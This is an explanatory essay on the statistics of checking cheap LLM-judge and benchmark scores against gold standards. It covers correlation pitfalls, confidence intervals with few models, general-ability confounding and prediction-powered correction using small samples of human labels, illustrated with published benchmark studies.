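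These models were close in rank but not always in score. The median gap on the left-out benchmark was 6.5 percentage points, so the proxy missed many differences that a buyer might care about. But the fall from over 80% to about 70% can't all be due to range restriction, because the two sets of results come from different models and benchmarks. The 209 comparisons also involve only about ten models, so they are far from independent. Two benchmarks can also legitimately disagree if they measure different skills.

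### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark that is too easy artificially narrows the range of scores. Two models that both get 95% or more have almost the same score, even if one can solve far harder problems than the other. Lin and Lin measured how consistently such small gaps reappear when the same models answer the same questions again. They used saved answers to three mathematics competitions from the MathArena project, which records four answers per question from each model. They split the answers in half in six ways, each time putting two of the four answers to each question in each half, which gave 180 answers per model per half.

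They then looked at pairs in which both models got at least 171 of the 180 answers right in the first half and one model led by a single answer, or 0.56 percentage points. In the second half of the benchmark, the order held in 24 of 32 cases and reversed in the other 8. The 32 cases cover only 20 different pairs, because some pairs recur in several splits. A proxy checked against a single run of this benchmark would therefore have looked poor on such pairs even if it had ranked the models' abilities perfectly.

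A ceiling in the gold standard causes a different problem from a ceiling in the proxy. When gold scores bunch together near 100%, they vary too little for any proxy to track, so the correlation falls for good and bad proxies alike. A harder set of questions fixes this. When the proxy reaches its ceiling first, the judge can't separate models that experts still can. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any answer that experts would score 85 or higher. Two models whose answers all score between 85 and 100 then get identical results, however many answers are graded. The range restriction formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes a linear relationship that no longer holds above 85.

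An easy benchmark may still be useful for weaker models. Lin and Lin give the example of two mathematics tests. Strong models score near the maximum on MATH-500, while weak models score near zero on the harder AIME. Each test can therefore distinguish between models that score about the same on the other.

### When the models hardly differ

When a team is making a single choice between two models at the same price, confusing near-equals does little harm, since the team gets a good model either way. The judge in the running example makes mostly small mistakes. Its average loss peaks at about 0.72 points, when the gap between the models is about 3 points. If a difference that small has no practical effect, the team can ignore the low correlation.

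The reply assumes that the team knows the models are nearly equal, but the team sees only the judge's scores. With this judge, two equally good models appear at least 5 points apart in 24% of cases, and a company might pay much more for the one that seems better. The true gap behind a 5-point lead also depends on which models are being compared. Among the original models, which have a spread of 10, a 5-point lead from the judge corresponds to a true lead of 4.6 points on average. On the shortlist, which has a spread of 2, it corresponds to only 1.5 points, because large differences in the judge's bias are more common there than large true gaps.

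Small mistakes also add up. Suppose a developer improves a product through 20 choices, each between two versions that are 1 point apart, and the judge's biases are independent each time. Always choosing the better version would gain 20 points over always choosing the worse one. Following the judge, which is right 59% of the time, would gain about 12 of those points and lose about 8 to mistakes. Tossing a coin would gain 10.

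The problem gets even worse when a team picks the winner from many similar models. If ten models have true scores with a spread of 2, the model with the highest judge score is on average 5.5 points above the group average by judge score, but only 1.7 points above it by true score. The model with the highest true score is on average 3.1 points above the group average. Picking by judge score therefore loses about 1.4 points of true quality on average, which may be tolerable, but publishing the winner's judge score overstates its quality by nearly 4 points.

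Two models with nearly equal averages can differ greatly on the questions that matter. A gap of 1 point over all medical questions could come from a gap of 20 points on the 5% of questions about children. A hospital should then compare the models on those questions separately and check the judge's accuracy on them too.

### What to report instead of a correlation

The first useful figure is the judge's error in score units, given as the average and standard deviation of its proxy biases across the checking set. The average matters for threshold decisions, and the standard deviation for comparing models. A reader can see from a standard deviation of 3 points, but not from a correlation of 0.958, that the judge can't be trusted with a gap of 1 point. If each model has only a few answers, part of the measured standard deviation is item noise, and the team should estimate that part separately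 because more answers would reduce it.

When a paper gives only the correlation and the spread of the gold scores, a reader can often recover the error. If the proxy and the gold standard use the same scale and differ only by bias and noise, then:

error = spread of gold scores × √(1 − r²)/r

Suppose one judge has a correlation of 0.95 on models with a spread of 10 points, and another has a correlation of 0.80 on models with a spread of 3 points. Their errors are 3.3 and 2.25 points, so the judge with the lower correlation is more accurate. If a proxy uses a different scale, as BLEU does, the team must first fit a line that converts proxy scores into gold scores, then report the error of the converted scores.

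The second figure is pairwise accuracy by size of gap. The team groups all pairs of models by gap, such as 0–2, 2–5 and over 5 points, and reports the number of pairs in each group and the share that the judge ordered correctly. It should count pairs that the gold standard can't separate on their own, since nobody knows their right order. Grouping by the gap in gold-standard scores shows how small a difference the judge can detect. Grouping by the gap in the judge's scores, as Mathur and colleagues did with BLEU, is more useful for someone who has only those scores and wants to know how far to trust a lead of 2 points. That person should look at the results for pairs of models about as similar as the new candidates, and at how many such pairs there were. If the checking set contained only three, the judge has hardly been tested for this decision, however high the overall correlation.

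## How many models a correlation rests on, and which

The sample size of a model-level correlation is the number of models, so the 0.95 in the medical example rests on a sample of ten. Collecting more answers makes each model's average more precise, but it can't show how the judge's bias varies among untested models.

### Confidence intervals for a few models

The sampling distribution of r is lopsided near 1, so statisticians calculate its confidence interval with a transformation introduced by Ronald Fisher:

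z = ½ × ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

For n models, z is approximately normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). With r = 0.9 and ten models, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.73 to 2.21. Converted back to r, the interval is 0.62 to 0.98.

| Models | Interval for r = 0.90 | Interval for r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
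| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

If scores are normally distributed, the interval of 0.80 to 0.99 means that the medical judge puts between 5% and 21% of pairs of models in the wrong order. A hospital might accept a judge that gets 5% of pairs wrong but reject one that gets 21% wrong.

The formula treats the tested models as a random sample of the models the team will use the judge on. If the team cares only about the ten models it has tested, it needs neither this interval nor the judge, because it already has the doctors' scores. For Spearman's coefficient the interval is approximate and usually a little too narrow.

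Many benchmark papers don't quantify uncertainty. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

### Why related models count for less

Fisher's formula also assumes that the models are independent. Models from one developer often share training data, methods and writing style, so a judge that overrates one of them will probably overrate the others. The second and third models from a family therefore add little new information.

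Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. With m models per family and a correlation of c between the errors within a family, n models count as about n/[1 + (m − 1) × c] independent ones. If 12 models come from four families of three and c is 0.5, they count as about six, and the confidence interval for r = 0.9 widens from 0.67–0.97 to 0.33–0.99.

c is usually unknown, so resampling whole families is a better way to calculate the interval. A simpler check is to leave out each family in turn and see how much the correlation changes.

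### Two headline correlations from 2024

In 2024, researchers proposed two cheap substitutes for the user votes of Chatbot Arena. One was a revised version of AlpacaEval. In this benchmark, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The model's score is its win rate.

The original AlpacaEval rewarded long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised the baseline model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. They then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and recalculated every win rate with the length difference set to zero. This narrowed the baseline model's range to 41.9–51.6% and raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot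 Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correlation of 0.98 was computed from 38 models, which gives an interval of about 0.96 to 0.99. The evidence that it improves on the original 0.94 is weaker, with a p-value of 0.07. The 0.94 had also looked excellent, despite large errors in the original scores. One version of GPT-4 rose 20 places on the full leaderboard of more than 120 models once length no longer counted.

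The other substitute was Arena-Hard, which costs about $20 per model. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) used a language model to select 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. They compared three benchmarks on 20 of the Arena's top models. The intervals in the table come from Fisher's formula.

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena | Approximate 95% interval | Kendall's tau |
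|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.97 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.97 | 0.78 |
| MT-Bench | 0.90 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.64 |

These Spearman correlations are too close to show which benchmark correlates best with the Arena. AlpacaEval's correlation is 0.92 here, compared with 0.98 on the 38 models. Range restriction would cause about that drop if the spread of ability halved. Arena-Hard also has an advantage because its prompts come from the Arena, so the result may not hold for other users' questions.

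The abstract gives a higher figure for Arena-Hard, a "98.6% correlation" with human preference rankings. That figure is agreement with confidence, and the corresponding Spearman coefficient is 96.7%. Each pair of models scores 1 if both benchmarks confidently favour the same model, −1 if they confidently favour different ones, and 0 if either can't separate the two. Li and colleagues define agreement with confidence as the average score over all pairs. Chatbot Arena separates only 85.8% of pairs among the 20 models, so the average could not exceed 85.8%, yet the paper reports 90.9% for Arena-Hard. The published figures probably leave out the pairs that score 0, which are the close ones.

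Other researchers soon relied on these correlations. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training models from preference data, cites the 0.98 correlation when it adopts AlpacaEval as an evaluation. Studies of training methods usually compare versions of one base model, which differ far less than the 38 models used to compute that correlation. Both correlations cover only models from April 2024 or earlier, so neither is evidence about the models of 2026.

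### How the choice of models and reference changes the result

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the agreement between benchmarks depends on choices that researchers often make arbitrarily. Using scores for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks, it recalculated the agreement many times with different subsets of models.

With small subsets of models, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau approached 0.25. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were included. A researcher who tested a handful of models could therefore have reported either moderate or nearly perfect agreement between the same two benchmarks. Agreement was also lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among models drawn at random, and different benchmarks almost never ranked the top three models in the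 same order.

The choice of reference benchmark matters as much. On 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are meant to measure how well chatbots answer open-ended requests. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages several question-answering tests, had a tau of 0.81 with the knowledge test MMLU and 0.36 with Chatbot Arena. Someone who chooses the reference after seeing the results can usually find one that gives a high correlation.

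Whether a benchmark meets a fixed threshold can also depend on the correlation measure, because Pearson's r was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. A tau of 0.7 corresponded to an r of about 0.81, so a benchmark could fail a threshold of 0.8 on tau but pass it on r.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend:

- using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range of ability
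- averaging several suitable benchmarks into one reference
- judging a correlation against those that other benchmarks achieve with the same reference
- reporting results for groups of closely ranked models as well as for all models

Following the first three recommendations cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. The fourth is still necessary because of range restriction. Averaging references can also change the question, as when a team wants to know what doctors think of medical answers but adds general benchmarks to the reference.

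### A worked audit of RehearsalBench

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) checks a correlation based on few models in unusual detail. The benchmark tests whether language models can predict the effects of operational changes, such as new staffing or an AI voice agent, in simulated bank contact centres. The gold standard is how well the same models predict the outcomes of 33 real changes at organisations. Across 12 models, the Spearman correlation between the benchmark and gold-standard rankings was 0.92.

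| Data used | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 12 models and 33 changes | 0.92 |
| Without the most influential model | 0.90 |
| Without changes whose source a model had identified | 0.83 |
| Without the two changes at a US bank | 0.73 |

Leaving out any single model barely changes the correlation, so the result doesn't depend on one outlier. It depends far more on the real changes, two of which (out of 33) account for the fall from 0.92 to 0.73. Several models have nearly equal scores on the real changes, so a small shift changes their ranking.

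Siddiqui and Perera's 95% interval for the correlation is 0.50 to 0.92. They resampled the real changes but kept the 12 models and their benchmark scores fixed, so the interval reflects only uncertainty from the choice of changes. Fisher's formula, which concerns the choice of models, gives 0.73 to 0.98. Neither interval covers both sources of uncertainty, so the real uncertainty is greater than either suggests. Ten of the 12 models also come from four developers, and the paper doesn't report the correlation with each developer's models left out.

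A separate test found only modest evidence (p = 0.07) that the models differed at all in their ability to predict the real changes. When a gold standard barely separates the models, a correlation with it would normally be well below 0.92, so the observed value is probably partly due to luck.

Siddiqui and Perera fixed their criteria for success before running the benchmark, which makes the result more credible. But they settled on the final set of 33 changes after they had the benchmark results. They also work partly within the company that built the benchmark, Afterflow. Outsiders can't repeat the audit because they keep the real cases private.

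The benchmark identified the better forecaster of real changes in 89% of pairs of models. Two publicly available rankings did worse, with 67% for the models' prices and 60% for the LMArena leaderboard, the successor to Chatbot Arena. So the benchmark measures something that neither price nor popularity captures. That may be skill at stating ranges that are neither too wide nor too narrow, rather than skill at estimating effects. Both scores reward such ranges, and models that stated them well for the simulated changes tended to do so for the real ones (ρ = 0.78).

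### What fifteen models can detect

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine automated tests of how persuasive language models are. In one test, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for money. Persuasiveness has no gold standard, so the researchers ran all nine tests on the same 15 models and checked whether the rankings agreed.

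With 15 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so an observed correlation must exceed roughly 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero. If the true correlation is 0.7, the observed one will pass that threshold about 85% of the time, but if it is 0.5, only about half the time. Fifteen models are therefore enough to separate strong agreement from none, but not to reliably tell moderate agreement from either.

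The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25, excluding one test that gave inconsistent results when repeated. The 95% interval, allowing for the choice of models, runs from 0.00 to 0.50. The interval is wide even though the average covers 28 pairs of tests, because every pair uses the same 15 models.

| Comparison among the eight reliable tests | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| All models | 0.25 |
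| After correcting for measurement noise | 0.29 |
| After excluding refused or empty attempts | 0.34 |
| After removing the effect of general ability | 0.15 |
| Ten models run locally | 0.35 |
| Five frontier models | 0.00 |
| Five tests of honest persuasion only | 0.56 |
| Three tests of manipulation only | 0.03 |

Seven different models came first across the nine tests. Noise explains little of this disagreement, since correcting for it raises the average correlation between tests only to 0.29, but refusals explain more. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion but in the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation, partly because it refused to take part. In a test that asked models to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its replies, so the score measured willingness as well as ability. Counting only replies that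 supported the false claim raised that test's average correlation with the others from −0.26 to 0.38.

The lack of agreement among the five frontier models matters most for safety decisions, but it is also the least certain result. Its reported interval, −0.16 to 0.19, comes from resampling the test items and doesn't account for the choice of models. Five other frontier models could give a very different average. The split between honest persuasion and manipulation is also tentative, because it was one of 18 ways of grouping eight tests and isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of groupings tried.

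### Choosing a judge on the models that test it

The measured correlation is also too high when a team chooses the proxy and checks it on the same few models. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for its judge on ten models and keeps the one with the highest correlation with the doctors. If every prompt has a true correlation of 0.80 and their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically show about 0.95. Real prompts for the same judge share many of their errors, which usually makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it.

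In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge and human raters score five models' interpretations of interviews with teachers. The judge's and the humans' overall rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.60, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.28). They also calculated 20 correlations between the judge's five measures and four human scores, and chose the judge's coherence score as the most reliable guide to overall quality. Its correlation with the overall human score was 0.67 (p = 0.22), but four of the five models had average coherence scores between 4.99 and 5.00 out of 5, so their order depended on thousandths of a point.

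Two of the 20 correlations were 0.90, with a reported p-value of 0.04. Five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, and ten of those give a coefficient of at least 0.9 or at most −0.9, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.08. The paper also recommends LLM judges for eliminating weak models because the judge and the raters agreed on the bottom two, but two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten.

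Selecting test items carries the same risk. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang et al., 2026) used 11 models to find the most informative items in 15 benchmarks, partly by favouring items that larger models in a family solve and smaller ones don't. With 35% of the items, the ranking of 14 models had an average Kendall's tau of 0.93 with the ranking from the full benchmarks. But 11 of those 14 models had been used to select the items, and the selected items were also part of the full benchmarks. The other three were the small, medium and large versions of one Qwen model, whose order is easy to predict. Their ranks moved by one place on average, which is reassuring, but three such models are a very limited check.

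The remedy is to choose the proxy on one set of models and report its correlation on another. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) used 300 models to select items and 50 others to test the selection, averaging the results over 50 random splits. Few teams have gold scores for that many models. With ten, a team can choose the prompt on nine, predict the tenth model's gold score, and repeat this for each model. Where possible, it should leave out whole model families, because testing on a close relative of a model used for selection adds little new evidence.

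### General ability as a common cause

Even a high correlation across a hundred independent models may not mean that a proxy measures the right quality. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two tests of different skills can rank models similarly.

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, finds that two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variance in standardised scores for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Scores on more varied benchmarks overlap less. For 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, eight dimensions are needed to account for the same share. General ability is therefore a large part of what benchmarks measure, but not all of it.

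Suppose a judge's scores correlate with the models' general ability at *a*, the doctors' scores correlate with it at *b*, and the two sets of scores have nothing else in common. The correlation between the judge's and doctors' scores is then *a* × *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.95, it is 0.90, even though the judge has no specific ability to recognise good medical answers.

The partial correlation shows what remains after removing general ability:

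partial r = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With r = 0.95, the partial correlation is (0.95 − 0.9025)/0.0975, or about 0.49. With ten models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.87, so the data can't show whether the judge adds anything. Removing general ability can eliminate a correlation. In the persuasion study, the correlation between two tests fell from 0.56 to −0.01 once Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the part that two standard benchmarks could predict.

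A shared dependence on general ability can be harmless. If the best general models also give the best medical advice, a judge that follows general ability will rank them well. But it will misjudge a model whose medical skill is unusually high or low for its general ability, such as one trained specially on clinical notes.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

The usual argument for a proxy relies only on convergent validity, meaning its correlation with other measures of the same thing. Psychologists also require discriminant validity, meaning a weaker correlation with measures of different things. A medical judge whose scores correlate as strongly with a mathematics test as with the doctors' ratings has convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

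Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both requirements to 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 families. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and dropped eight that didn't separate the models or had formatting problems. They then compared correlations within and between the groups, resampling whole model families to calculate the intervals.

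Benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension agreed with each other about as well across groups as within them. Giving each model a separate ability score for each of two benchmarks, instead of one shared score, improved predictions of its individual answers no more when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge than when both tested reasoning. By contrast, safety benchmarks for bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content often correlated weakly with others in their own group, possibly because these concepts have several distinct parts.

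Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring method better predicted how closely two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal agreed. Scoring by an LLM judge was the stronger predictor, and once they accounted for it, a shared concept no longer raised the correlation. Two evaluations scored by LLM judges may therefore agree partly because of the judges.

They also found that models' accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval, 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ asks questions such as which of two gym-goers is strong when the text doesn't say. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model can miss it through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning without making it less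 biased. By contrast, scores on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated far more strongly with similar tests than with any group of capability benchmarks.

The study can't show how much of the overlap between capability benchmarks comes from general ability, because it didn't remove that factor. It also checked its rankings against published ones for only three models, and reported a mean Spearman correlation of 0.74 on ten benchmarks. With three models, a random ordering has a 50% chance of giving a coefficient of at least 0.5.

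### Comparing the proxy with a trivial predictor

A team with few gold scores may not get a useful estimate of a partial correlation, but it can still check whether the proxy predicts those scores better than a readily available measure, such as release date or average score on public benchmarks. The table gives invented correlations with the doctors' scores, whose spread across models is 10 points. The typical error in predicting those scores from each measure is 10 × √(1 − r²).

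| Predictor | Correlation with doctors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.80 | 6.0 points |
| Average benchmark score | 0.93 | 3.7 points |
| LLM judge | 0.95 | 3.1 points |

The judge's correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence that it recognises good medical answers than it looks on its own. Its typical error is only 0.6 points lower than that of the average benchmark score, and ten models are too few to establish a difference that small. Trivial predictors like the average benchmark score can be this strong in practice, as Lin and Lin's combined benchmark ranking showed.

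The most informative models are those that the trivial predictor gets wrong, such as an older model that doctors prefer to a newer one, or two models with the same benchmark average but very different medical scores. A judge that ranks those pairs correctly is measuring something beyond general ability, but if it repeats the trivial predictor's mistakes, the team could have used that predictor's ranking instead. A team that can afford doctors' ratings for only a few more models should choose models with similar benchmark averages, because general ability does little to help the judge rank them.

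## Correcting cheap scores with a small sample of gold labels

A team can correct a judge's scores by having doctors rate a small random sample of the new model's answers. Comparing the judge's scores with the doctors' ratings on that sample estimates the judge's average error on that model, which the team then subtracts from the judge's average over all the answers. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's bias, however large, and usually gives a more precise result than the doctors' ratings alone. The gain in precision depends on how well the judge's scores correlate with the doctors' ratings across individual answers, not on the model-level correlation that papers usually report.

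### Subtracting the judge's measured error

Suppose a new model answers 2,100 medical questions. The judge scores every answer, and doctors rate a random 100 of them.

1. On the 2,000 answers that only the judge scored, its average is 74.
2. On the other 100, the judge's average is 75 and the doctors' is 68, so the judge scores 7 points too high.
3. The corrected estimate is 74 − 7, or 67.

With N items that have only a proxy score and n items that have both scores, the estimator and its variance are:

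estimate = average proxy score over the N items + average of (gold − proxy) over the n items

variance = Var(proxy)/N + Var(gold − proxy)/n

The judge's bias enters the two parts of the estimate with opposite signs, so it cancels out on average. Any bias in the doctors' ratings remains, because the method estimates what the doctors would have said.

The first part of the variance is small when N is large. The second depends on how consistent the judge's errors are, and it would be zero for a judge that was always exactly 7 points too high. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for the doctors' ratings and 25 for the judge's scores, and the two correlate at 0.8. Their difference then has a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance is 625/2,000 + 225/100, or 2.56, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 2 for the doctors' 100 ratings alone.

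If the correlation were only 0.3, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 2.75 points, so the team would do better to ignore the judge. A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average gold score + λ × (average proxy score over the N items − average proxy score over the n items)

The part in brackets shows whether the doctors happened to receive better or worse answers than usual. A λ of 1 gives the original method and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The value with the lowest variance is:

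λ = Cov(gold, proxy) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(proxy)]

With a correlation of 0.8, λ is 400/(1.05 × 625), or 0.61. The judge scored the doctors' sample 1 point higher than the rest, so the estimate is 68 − 0.61, or about 67.4, with a standard error of 1.25 points. Without the judge, doctors would have to rate 256 answers to match that precision. At $6.40 a rating, the judge saves nearly $1,000.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the method on six sets of human-rated translations from WMT. With only the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge, 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

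The method is less reliable with very few labels, because the team must estimate both λ and the variance from the same small sample. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulations, a test had a false positive rate of 8.8% instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those from randomly flipping the signs of the differences, kept the rate at about 5%.

### How many labels a judge can save

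The sample efficiency factor is how many times larger a plain gold sample would have to be to match the corrected estimate. In the example it is 2.56. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that it can't exceed:

1/(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold scores across the items of one model. More judge scores bring the factor closer to this limit but never past it. For pass-or-fail scores and randomly chosen labels, the tuned estimator provably has the lowest variance of any unbiased method.

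| Correlation across one model's items (ρ) | Largest possible factor | Share of gold labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |

This formula requires the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold scores across a single model's answers, not a model-level correlation. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena was computed across the averages of 38 models. Using it in the formula would give a factor of 25 and wrongly suggest that a team could drop 96% of its gold labels. In the earlier example of averaging, a judge had a model-level correlation of about 0.95 over 1,000 answers per model. If the real quality of a model's answers varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, that judge's scores for a single model correlate with the gold scores at only 20/40, or 0.5, so the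 largest possible factor is 1.3.

Correlations in practice are often lower still. Across the six translation datasets, Gao and colleagues found average correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 for the segments of a single system, and only 0.17 to 0.25 for the difference between two systems on the same segment. These averages include weak metrics as well as strong ones. A correlation of 0.25 saves about 6% of the labels.

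Question difficulty probably explains part of the gap. A judge that can only tell which questions are hard can still improve the estimate of one model's average, because its scores show whether the doctors' sample was unusually easy. When two models answer the same questions, much of the effect of difficulty cancels out, so the judge's scores improve the comparison less. Using the same questions is still the better design. When Gao and colleagues simulated giving each system different segments, the variance of the corrected comparison rose by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

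They propose choosing a metric by its average squared correlation with human score differences, since this estimates the share of labels it would save. The resulting ranking of metrics differed substantially from rankings by model-level agreement. Because the correlation is squared, a metric that consistently gives worse translations higher scores can still rank well, with a negative λ.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving either. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a judge that passes a random 90% of them agrees with the experts on 82%, but its scores have zero correlation with the experts' scores, so using it saves no expert labels.

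Dorner and colleagues note that in 2018, Arun Chaganty and colleagues improved efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic metrics of the time. Later studies with LLM judges rarely improved it by more than 50%. In Dorner and colleagues' own tests, efficiency almost never doubled, and in theory it cannot more than double when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

### Deciding how many items to label, and which

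*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* treats the problem as two-stage sampling, in which an LLM rates every item and people rate a random subset. This lets a team plan the number of human ratings in advance. Let n* be the number it would need without a judge, N the number of items the LLM rates, and R² the squared correlation between the two kinds of rating. The paper's variance equation then gives the number of human ratings needed:

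n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

Suppose a team would need 200 gold labels to reach its target precision using gold labels alone (n* = 200). If it also has LLM ratings for 2,000 items (N = 2,000), and their squared correlation with the gold labels is 0.70 (R² = 0.70), it needs only 65 gold labels. Unlimited LLM ratings would reduce that to no fewer than 60. If R² is 0.25, the team needs 154 gold labels with the same 2,000 ratings. These savings are calculated, not observed in a trial.

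The weak point is that R² has to come from a pilot study. If the pilot suggests 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, the 65 ratings give the precision of 126 human ratings instead of 200. The paper therefore suggests planning with a deliberately low R².

A team can also label a larger share of some kinds of items than of others, as long as it sets the sampling rates itself and weights the labels to match. If doctors rate 10% of routine answers and 50% of answers about drug doses, each routine rating counts for ten answers and each dosage rating for two. In the paper's example, the judge is good on one half of 1,000 items (R² = 0.8) and poor on the other half (R² = 0.3). The cheapest plan takes 33 human ratings from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total, compared with about 101 at a single rate. The calculated saving reaches 12.9% when the R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, and barely exceeds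 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3.

Choosing the next item based on earlier results is harder to do correctly. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that the choice of items or pairs of models doesn't depend on previous answers. The paper is part of newer work that relaxes this assumption, and it does so for ranking models while people are still voting.

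Another approach is to use the judge selectively. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If the judge's verdicts and people's verdicts are each split evenly, this agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, enough to save at most 13% of the human labels. The paper therefore trains a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and uses it to identify the comparisons on which the judge is useful.

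*Metric Match* chooses items for a different purpose, to estimate how well a judge agrees with people. It first measures the judge's agreement with several other language models on all the items. It then draws 20 random subsets, picks the one on which that agreement is closest to its value on the full set, and sends only that subset to human raters. Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and the number of human labels needed by 32.5%. In a medical case, it saved $1,041.67.

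The method doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, but its typical error is smaller. It assumes that subsets representative of agreement between models are also representative of agreement with people. The gain was smaller for deciding whether a judge met a required level of agreement, where the method beat random selection in 65% of comparisons.

### Reusing a correction for other models

Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can differ so much between models that a team has to measure it for each one, rather than measure it on one model and reuse the result. With 100 labels per model, 20 models would need 2,000 labels instead of 100.

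Schultzberg's example of two chatbot versions shows the danger. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, and 5% of the bad answers from either. A correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for medical screening recovers the true rate from these figures:

true rate = (pass rate − share of bad answers passed) / (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

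This gives (58.55 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 63% for the old version, which is correct. A team that reuses the old 90% for the new version gets (58.30 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 62.7% and still concludes that the new version is worse. With the correct figure of 87%, it gets the true value of 65%.

Landesberg and Narayan reuse a correction but test whether it still applies. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, works as follows:

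1. Collect gold scores for a sample of one model's answers.
2. Fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected gold scores. It can have any shape that never falls as the judge's score rises, and it can take the length of the answer into account.
3. Apply the curve to the judge's scores for each new model and average the results.
4. Collect 50 to 200 gold scores for each new model and test whether the average error of the converted scores is zero.

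If a model fails the test, the team fits a new curve for it or declines to report its score. The deliberately unhelpful configuration failed because its converted scores were 31 points too high on a 100-point scale. In a separate coding experiment, GPT-4o-mini failed as a judge of its own programs because it overrated them by 6.5 points.

The confidence intervals must also account for uncertainty about the curve. Intervals that treated the curve as exact contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve on many resamples of the data, and adding the average remaining error on the labelled answers, raised that share to about 95%.

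The largest saving came from labelling 5% of one configuration's answers, or about 250. Evaluating all five configurations then cost $4.05 instead of $55, a 14-fold reduction, and 99% of pairs of configurations were ordered correctly. The reduction was 8.8-fold for a single configuration and fell to 3.5-fold when 25% of answers had labels. On average across all sample sizes and labelling rates, the method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. The judge's raw scores ordered 91% correctly, so calibration helped much more with the level of the scores than with their order. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful configuration, which was easy to rank last.

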